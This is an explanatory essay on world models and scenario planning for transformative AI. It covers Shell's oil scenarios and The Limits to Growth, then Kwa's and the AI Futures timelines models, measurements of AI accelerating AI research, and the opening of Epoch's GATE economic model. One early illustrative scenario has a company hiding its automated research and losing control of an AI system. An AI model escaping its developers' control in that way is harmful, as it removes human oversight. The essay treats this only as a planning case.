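# World Models and Scenario Planning for Transformative AI

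## What a world model is and how it supports scenario planning

A world model is an explicit account of what its makers think causes what, written so that other people can check the assumptions, change them and see what follows. It may be a set of equations, a causal map, the rules of a game or a simulation that runs on language models. Scenario planning means testing plans against several plausible futures instead of one predicted future. Researchers use the two together to think about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and to help governments, companies and funders choose what to prepare.

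### Forecasts, scenarios and world models

Suppose a government must decide whether to build an emergency AI response team now or wait. The team needs engineers, security clearances and working agreements with AI companies, which take eighteen months to put in place.

A forecast is a probability, or a probability distribution, for a question whose answer people can later check. An official might hear, for example, that AI systems have a 20 percent chance of doing more than half of all AI research by the end of 2028. That is useful, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that a decision-maker learns little from the number alone about whether a particular action would change the odds. The official also doesn't learn how much notice the government would get.

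A scenario is one path into the future under a particular set of assumptions, and it need not be assigned a probability. In one scenario, a company automates most of its research in the spring, keeps this secret, and loses control of a system the following winter. In another, the same progress takes years and the company sells each new system as it goes, so officials notice problems before they become serious.

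The world model generates both stories, and a very small one is enough for this question. Let T be the number of months between when AI starts doing most AI research and the first emergency the government has to handle. Let H be the number of months the company hides this change from outsiders. The warning time is then W = T − H, and waiting for a public sign works only if W is longer than the eighteen months it takes to build the team. If T is 30 and H is 6, the government has two years of warning and can wait. If T is 12 and H is still 6, it has only six months, so the team is ready a year after the emergency starts.

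Changing T or H produces a new scenario. A law requiring companies to report such progress would change the model itself, because it would add a causal link from the government's own action to H. A world model is therefore a structure of causal pathways, and a scenario changes the parameters of that structure but not the pathways. This distinction is useful, though it can blur in practice because a careful modeller may include a link and set its strength to zero.

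A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes after an action. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, gives Genie 3 and V-JEPA 2 as examples. Genie 3 generates the next frame of a scene after a player's move, and V-JEPA 2 produces abstract representations that a robot arm can use to plan. A learned model's account of cause and effect is stored in the network's weights, where people cannot easily read or challenge it, whereas a world model for scenario planning is meant to let people do both.

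### Shell and *The Limits to Growth*

The French government, RAND and the US military were using scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Edward Newland and Pierre Wack, the former head of planning for Shell's French arm, introduced the method at the company. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes their work as never really an attempt to predict the future.

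Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, objects that forecasts are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but don't help when the world shifts. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and it usually does. Wack cites the summer of 1981, when the median of five prominent forecasts put US growth for 1982 at 2.1 percent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

Wack's first scenarios did not help much either. In France, his team took two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, and combined them into four futures. Managers saw these as four simplistic, conflicting strategies. The planners made progress when they began to separate uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. After heavy monsoon rain on the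 upper Ganges, for example, planners can predict that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

The planners then compared each oil producer's reserves with its ability to spend the income. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so it had an interest in higher prices and perhaps lower output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but would then earn more than it could usefully spend. They concluded that a sharp price rise was coming and that only its date and size remained uncertain. They had a causal model of the oil market, much of it in words.

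To show managers how implausible their own expectations were, the team also wrote out what would have to be true for business to go on as usual. This became known as the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil province would yield the reserves that 1985 demand would require, though Shell's exploration staff gave each one a 30 percent chance. (For just three provinces with independent chances, the probability that all would succeed is 0.3³, or under 3 percent.) The second was that producers would willingly drain their reserves to suit their customers, and the third was that no war or accident would ever call for spare capacity.

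The evidence that Shell's scenarios changed decisions before the 1973 oil shock is thinner than the company's reputation suggests. The 1972 scenarios put the supply disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the scenarios in the months after seeing them, and only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. The slow response persuaded Wack that his task was to change managers' mental models. His team's 1973 set included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late. Shell used them to measure regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan available for that future. A government could make the same calculation for a response team that sits idle for five years. This history comes from Wack's own account of a unit he led.

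World models also descend from system dynamics, which models feedback, where a change in one quantity alters a second, which affects the first in turn. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described a "world model" based on a prototype by Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had about a hundred causal links between population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution, and simulated the years 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, industry grows until extracting scarce resources takes the capital needed to replace worn-out machines. The industrial base then collapses, and population falls after a delay.

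Meadows and colleagues were interested in the general shape of a model run, not its exact dates. Where data were poor, as for the effect of pollution on life expectancy, they tried several curves to see whether the overall behaviour changed. It hardly did, so they kept a conservative guess. They justified the exercise by arguing that decision-makers already use models, mostly in their heads, and that writing a model down lets critics inspect every assumption and lets a computer trace the consequences without error.

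Critics responded, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recount their main objections in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Nearly all concern links missing from the model. The model had no prices, so scarcity could not push people to use less or find substitutes, and it gave fixed shares of capital to farming, industry and mining regardless of need. A modeller using it in 1900 would have predicted catastrophe for the twentieth century. Lempert and colleagues conclude that a model's structure determines which futures it can represent, and that no test can prove the structure right for the long term. This is a serious limit because an analyst in the response-team example could try ten thousand values of T and H and never discover the effect of a reporting law that the model omits.

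### Why transformative AI is hard to plan for

Transformative AI has no precedent, whereas Shell's planners had decades of data on oil. Forecasters normally start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events, but Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that nobody can count how often humanity has succeeded or failed at such a transition.

The process may also reinforce itself. When AI systems do part of AI research, each generation can speed up the next, and past rates of progress become a poor guide to future ones. In February 2026 OpenAI described its GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues note another feedback loop: a forecast of early arrival attracts money and talent, which may bring the date forward.

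Experts disagree about the future of AI, and sometimes their own answers are inconsistent. Katja Grace and her co-workers asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when they asked a similar-sounding question in 2023, about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Debate does not reliably resolve such disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions, spend months debating the risk of human extinction from AI, and Convergence Analysis reports that the two groups' estimates did not converge.

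### RAND's three cruxes

A crux is an assumption that separates two views of the future, so settling it would change at least one of them. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AI's future to three cruxes: capability, diffusion and takeoff. Most models of AI futures vary at least one of the three. Their review is a synthesis that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, so it is more useful as a guide to the dispute than as new evidence for any side.

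The dispute about capability is whether existing methods, with more computing power, more data and incremental improvements, will lead to human-level general ability. Those who think so point to how consistently performance has improved with scale. Others, including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that language models lack the means to plan or to understand the physical world, and that a different design is needed. Sarma and colleagues would look at whether the gains from training runs that cost $10 billion or more carry over to tasks that are really new. For the government with the response team, the answer affects how soon the emergency could come.

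Diffusion is the spread of an existing AI capability into everyday economic and public use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Either may be the right precedent, and very capable systems might also help remove the obstacles to their own adoption. Separating capability from diffusion resolves much apparent disagreement, because a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The speed of diffusion also affects where the response team should look for danger, which would be concentrated in a few companies if diffusion is slow but would extend to hospitals and power grids as well if it is fast.

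Takeoff refers to the period of capability growth after AI can do most AI research, and to the speed of that growth. Some expect smooth acceleration with visible effects at each step, some expect years of progress within months inside a laboratory, and others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress for a decade or more. Definitions of "slow takeoff" also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses it for one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Even a four-year doubling implies growth of about 19 percent a year. Takeoff largely determines T in the small model above. Fast takeoff with slow diffusion is the worst combination for a government that waits, because outsiders would see very little before the emergency.

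The way parameters combine into scenarios is a good reason to have a world model. Convergence Analysis treats a scenario as a set of parameters with a value for each, so three parameters with three possible values each already give 27 scenarios. Kyle Kilian and co-authors listed 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to read, and judging each parameter separately would miss that the effect of one often depends on another. For example, someone may welcome early transformative AI if it is easy to make safe but dread it if it is hard.

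### Deep uncertainty and the order of work

The usual rule for decisions under risk is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Suppose the response team costs $40 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if an emergency came before a team started later could be ready. Building it now is worth the money if the probability of such an emergency exceeds 2 percent ($40 million divided by $2 billion). The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't settle the government's decision if one adviser puts the probability at 1 percent, which favors waiting, and another puts it at 10 percent, which favors building.

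Lempert and colleagues call this condition deep uncertainty. It arises when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of what drives the future or the probabilities of the model's inputs. It can also involve disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Lempert and colleagues therefore ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

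Planners first set out their assumptions about what they can't control, such as the speed of takeoff or the secrecy of companies, and agree on how they will judge success. They then build a model that connects those assumptions, and their own possible actions, to results. They vary the assumptions to produce scenarios and test each plan against all of them, such as building the team now, waiting, or hiring a small core that can grow. Finally, they arrange money, staff and legal powers, often with a trigger, which is the level of a measurable signal at which the next step takes effect. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. In the small model above, a government that starts hiring only at that signal is too late in every scenario with less than eighteen months of warning, so it would have to choose an earlier signal or start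 building the team without one.

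## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

A government that plans to act once AI does more than half of AI research needs a rough estimate of when that will happen and how quickly AI will improve afterwards. Several researchers have modelled this mathematically. Their models share one feedback loop and differ mostly in how strongly other forces slow it down.

### The feedback loop

When researchers improve algorithms, training data and training methods, a company gets a more capable AI system from the same chips. The system takes over part of the researchers' work, so they get more done and the next improvement arrives sooner. Modellers usually measure capability as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute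 rises fourfold.

Two factors counteract this speedup. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. They also need chips to test their ideas, so even a company with unlimited labour would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

In an influential 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, then projected when growth in computing and algorithmic efficiency would supply it. The median date for transformative AI was 2050, but the model left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimated the requirement the same way and added the loop. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20 percent of them. In the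 model, AI that can do some of the tasks adds research labour, which shortens the time until it can do the rest. With Davidson's own settings, human-level AI arrived in 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recounts this history in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and notes that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. Epoch AI's GATE model includes a similar mechanism in a model of the whole economy.

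Cotra and Davidson had to guess how an AI system compares with a brain. Newer models start instead from what AI systems can already do.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The smallest of the newer models comes from Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

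f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

The first gives the speed at which algorithms improve, and the second gives the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The constants are α, ζ, β, v and E, all other quantities change over time, and the logarithms are natural.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of algorithms (S′ is its rate of change) | Grows 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
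| f | Fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to computing power | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1; labour's share, α/(α + ζ), is 0.12 to 0.35 |
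| β | How fast new ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How fast extra capability turns into automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from f and v at the start |
| σ | Logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | Turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1 |

AI enters the model through the term L/(1 − f). Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human labour. Kwa also assumes that AI is never the bottleneck, and that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. The result is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up all the time. If coding takes 40 percent of a team's time and AI makes it instant, the team works 1/(1 − 0.4), or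 about 1.7, times as fast.

The model then multiplies labour by computing power, each raised to a power below 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Ten times the labour alone therefore yields less than ten times the research. The last factor makes progress harder as S rises. If β were 0, a steady research effort would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year, whereas if β were 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

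In the second equation, f is 50 percent when effective compute, CS, equals E. Raising f to 73 percent requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is about 4.5 to 67 across Kwa's range for 1/v. The curve flattens as f approaches 100 percent, so AI never does quite all research tasks.

Kwa draws each parameter independently from a triangular distribution and runs the model many times. The median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research is in 2032 (the note gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). In most runs, algorithms in 2035 are between a thousand and ten million times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses and says the whole project took about fifteen hours.

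### A worked example

We use the midpoints of two of these ranges, which are f = 0.375 in January 2026 and 1/v = 2.85. We also assume that effective compute keeps growing at its starting rate of 5 × 2.6, or 13-fold a year.

The inverse of the logistic function is ln(f/(1 − f)), which equals −0.51 at the start and 4.60 when f is 0.99, a difference of 5.11. Multiplying this difference by 2.85 gives the required rise in effective compute, 14.6 natural-log units, or a factor of about two million. At 13-fold growth per year, effective compute gains ln 13, or 2.56, units a year, so f reaches 0.99 after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031.

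f passes 50 percent in the summer of 2026 and 90 percent at the start of 2029. The rise from 90 to 99 percent takes nearly as long as everything before it. The government in the response-team example would have about five years between AI doing half of AI research and AI doing 99 percent of it. That gap shrinks to 2.7 years if 1/v is 1.5 and grows to 7.5 years if 1/v is 4.2.

This shortcut holds the growth of S at 5-fold a year, whereas in the full model that growth rate changes with f, L and C. As AI takes over more tasks and f rises from 0.375 to 0.99, human labour per remaining task rises by a factor of 62.5 even if no one is hired. But α is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so this raises research output by a factor of only 2.4. Growth in computing power has a larger effect, by itself nearly doubling research output every year until 2029. After that, both computing power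 and the workforce grow more slowly, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

At least with middling parameter values, the factors that slow progress outweigh the feedback loop, so the yearly rate of improvement falls even while the loop is operating. In a numerical run of the full equations with every parameter at its midpoint, S grows about 4.2-fold a year in 2028 and less than 3-fold a year by 2031. AI reaches 99 percent after about seven years, in early 2033. Kwa's own simulations also show very fast growth that is slower than exponential.

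Kwa's sensitivity test varies one parameter at a time while the others keep their usual spread. β and 1/v move the date most, but even a β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push it into 2036. Labour's share has little effect because labour and computing power are both growing fast and either can drive progress. From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

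That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. The test only tries other values in the same equations, whereas critics of *The Limits to Growth* objected mainly to links that its model left out. Kwa's equations have no separate terms for training data, or for investors who stop paying for chips because revenue disappoints. Kwa also cannot check the model against history, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

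### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's model is a simplification of the 33-parameter AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. The AI Futures Model has a similar equation for S but divides research into two skills, coding and what its developers call research taste, which means choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Separating the skills lets the model follow AI, in three stages, past the point where Kwa's stops.

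The coding stage ends with an Automated Coder, a system that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the developers start with METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. They guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and extrapolate the trend to that point. Then they adjust for slower growth in computing power and labour, for the help that AI gives before then, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, as in Kwa's model, but its upper limit is 105 percent, so AI does reach full automation.

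Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on research taste and on computing power for experiments. The developers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces human researchers, starting with the weakest. This second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can run AI research without people.

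In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. The developers define superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some runs, AI reaches superintelligence within months of full research automation. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips.

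Whether research taste alone can keep the acceleration going depends on m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as before. If algorithmic efficiency doubles while computing power and coding stay fixed, better taste multiplies research effort by 2^m, but harder ideas divide the percentage gain from each unit of effort by 2^β. So the next doubling comes sooner than the last only if m is greater than β. The developers call this acceleration a taste-only singularity.

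Each doubling of taste takes b times as long as the one before, where b = 2^(β/m − 1). In the developers' median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last unless something else speeds up the process. But m exceeds β in 38 percent of their simulations, which makes each doubling faster than the last, and b is below 0.7 in 17 percent. If b stayed at 0.7 and the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.3 years (1/(1 − 0.7)). Physical limits would stop the series before then, but a government would have little time to react. Even without a taste-only singularity, takeoff can be fairly quick because companies keep adding chips.

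Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the developers of the AI Futures Model, each ran it with their own parameter values. The median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's values and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Both then made their personal forecasts later, Lifland's mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's 2030. Lifland did so because the model might contain mistakes and doesn't represent shortages of training data. But Lifland forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, raising the probability of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Planners should distinguish the model's results, which follow from its equations, from these personal forecasts, which also include judgement about what the equations miss.

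### One parameter, twenty-one years

Kwa found that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes that long, ten of them take 40 months and make the horizon about a thousand times as long. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into the same 40 months (4/(1 − 0.9)). A small change in this parameter, which nobody can measure well, can therefore shift the date of reaching a given horizon by decades.

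The developers prefer a curve that bends upward because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which a steady exponential trend would never show. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. It moved back to 2030 when he used a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's earlier estimate was seven months, and the models of 2024 and 2025 suggest about three and a half. The same broad method therefore gives dates five years apart, depending on the shape of the curve and the period of data used.

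Kwa also doubts that a time horizon as long as three years is well defined, because long projects involve more feedback from managers and more small details than short ones. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or of a hundred years.

The parameter also seemed to affect takeoff. When Kwa raised it from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers attributed most of this increase to the Automated Coder arriving later. Delaying it to about the end of 2039 produced a takeoff of just over four years whichever parameter caused the delay, because computing power was growing more slowly by then. In this model, early arrival therefore tends to go with fast takeoff, which is harder to handle for a government that needs eighteen months to build a team.

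Kwa's model leaves out time horizons, a weak input, and still gives a date in the early 2030s. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the model takes its basic form from the larger AI Futures model and some of its parameter values from other timelines models. The two models also differ on whether extra labour can always make up for scarce chips, which matters for fast takeoff. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour always can. The AI Futures developers limit how much extra labour can speed up research, and their 90 percent range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so the choice mainly affects the fastest runs.

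Neither model had an obvious replacement by late 2026. METR's *Notes* include nothing newer from Kwa on timelines up to mid-November. A July entry by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham does describe a new paper on whether such feedback can sustain itself. The AI Futures team attached a separate takeoff forecast to its scenario *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). The team writes in the scenario's introduction that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. The AI Futures Model allows for a much longer wait. With Lifland's parameters, about one run in ten has no Automated Coder before 2062.

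### How much AI research does AI do?

Both models were published before most of the useful measurements existed. Planners would most like to observe f, and companies have begun to release figures that resemble it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, gives the most detailed set of figures. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out that success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

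A completion rate of 46 percent doesn't make f equal to 0.46, because it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that high-level planning made up a minimal share of those tasks in the summer. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours also needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's other headline figure is that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, AI would be doing 3.1/4.1 of the work, or 76 percent, which the worked example reaches only in late 2027. But agents are cheap enough to do many things that no one would have paid a person to do, so AI's true share of useful work is probably lower.

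Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that this made individual researchers there more than twice as productive, but colleagues at METR disagreed. Google DeepMind's experience supports those colleagues. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lack of a significant speed-up is roughly what Amdahl's law implies for a company where writing code was never the main constraint.

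The company's account had changed by late November, when The News International reported on an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Something may have changed within weeks, or AI may be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. The October report is the better evidence because it rested on an internal index of capability, though it is older.

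The government with the response team can't tell from the published figures whether AI really passed the halfway mark in the summer of 2026, as it does in the worked example.

### Has research sped up?

The alternative is to measure how fast AI systems are improving, without using f. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to the summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

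That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the central figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't examine the inference that AI caused the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

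Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to make up the difference. In Kwa's starting values, effective compute grew by 2.56 log units a year, with 1.61 from algorithms and 0.96 from computing power. Doubling the total to 5.13 would require 4.17 from algorithms, or 2.6 times their earlier pace. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments, which Cotra assumes matter equally. The required increase in labour is then the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff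 informally report. The tenfold figure refers to researchers working ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

In Kwa's model, AI multiplies research output by (1/(1 − f))^α. With α at 0.21, the same measured factor of 2.6 requires about 90 times the labour per task. That puts f at 0.99, a level the model does not forecast until 2032. This agrees with Cotra's result, because the AI Futures developers treat a tenfold gain in speed as roughly equivalent to a hundredfold gain in numbers. Even METR's lower figure of 1.4 would put f at about 0.9.

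It is hard to believe that AI already does 99 percent of the research at Anthropic, so at least one assumption in this chain must be wrong. Labour may count for more than Kwa assumed. Raising α to 0.35, the top of the range, lowers f to 0.93. AI may also improve research in ways that a fixed list of tasks can't represent, for instance by helping people choose better experiments. Or most of the acceleration may have another cause.

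nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes such a cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models show a similar jump in late 2025 and none in 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-time benefit a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 jump, because they weren't good enough then. METR's own account leaves some room for this, since it finds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 and gives AI most of the credit only for the current pace.

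If the faster pace comes from a new training method, the benefit is one-time and will run out. If AI is responsible, the faster pace produces AI systems that are better at research, which could speed up progress again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Kwa's equations are a weak reason for caution about that extrapolation. In them, ideas getting harder to find can outweigh a large increase in labour, but the equations fit the Anthropic figures badly.

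### Measuring progress in algorithms

Kwa's starting growth rate for S, 5-fold a year, is high compared with published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that algorithms become about three to four times as efficient each year. With a starting rate of 3-fold a year, the worked example takes 7.1 years to reach 99 percent instead of 5.7.

The source of the gains also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and could not include companies' private methods. If the result holds at larger scale, though,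 much of S depends on collecting and filtering data. Neither model represents this work separately, and AI may be better or worse at it than at the rest of research.

The newest evidence on S comes from pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models that the company has trained since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He hoped that developers would adopt the measure for shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data, leaving out an internal model. In this fit, loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026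 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that S is growing seven times as fast. Loss and efficiency are measured in different units, and more computing power also lowers loss. Loss also misses much of the improvement from later phases of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which those later phases improved OpenAI's models enormously. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning while publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

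Broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers offered in early December to explain this. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, so a model that predicts text better may not improve as much on tests that reward long answers.

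Even if the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human ideas at once, with plenty of unused computing power available for them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the time of the break in much the same way. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is speeding up the research instead, the steep decline should continue through the models of 2027, and Kwa's 5-fold a year will start to look too low.

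## Modelling the effect on the economy

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model forecast only how capable AI becomes. Economic models extend the forecast to output, investment, wages and jobs. To do this, a modeller has to decide how much of the economy's work AI can do, how much of that work firms hand over to it, and how much the tasks left to people hold back everything else.

### From investment to output in GATE

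The fullest attempt so far is *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), splits this loop into three modules. The first turns money into effective compute:

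C′ = C · S′/S − δC + I · H · S

C is effective compute (unlike Kwa's C, it includes better algorithms) and S is the efficiency of algorithms. H is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, I is hardware investment after the extra costs of expanding quickly, and δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, about 30 percent a year. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every chip already in use, whereas better hardware helps only with new purchases. Research spending raises S and H with diminishing returns, each up to a ceiling. Nobody knows where the ceilings are, and users can set the one for algorithms anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level.

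The second module gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C_train / C_start) / log(C_full / C_start)

Here f₀ is the fraction at the start and C_train is the effective compute behind the largest training run. AI begins to take over more tasks when C_train reaches C_start, and can do all of them at C_full. If C_full is 10,000 times C_start, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Compute not used for training is used to run "digital workers", which GATE counts by the number of people needed to do the same amount of a task.

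The third module combines people, digital workers and other resources into output, Y:

Y = A · Z^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

Z = (∫₀¹ zᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

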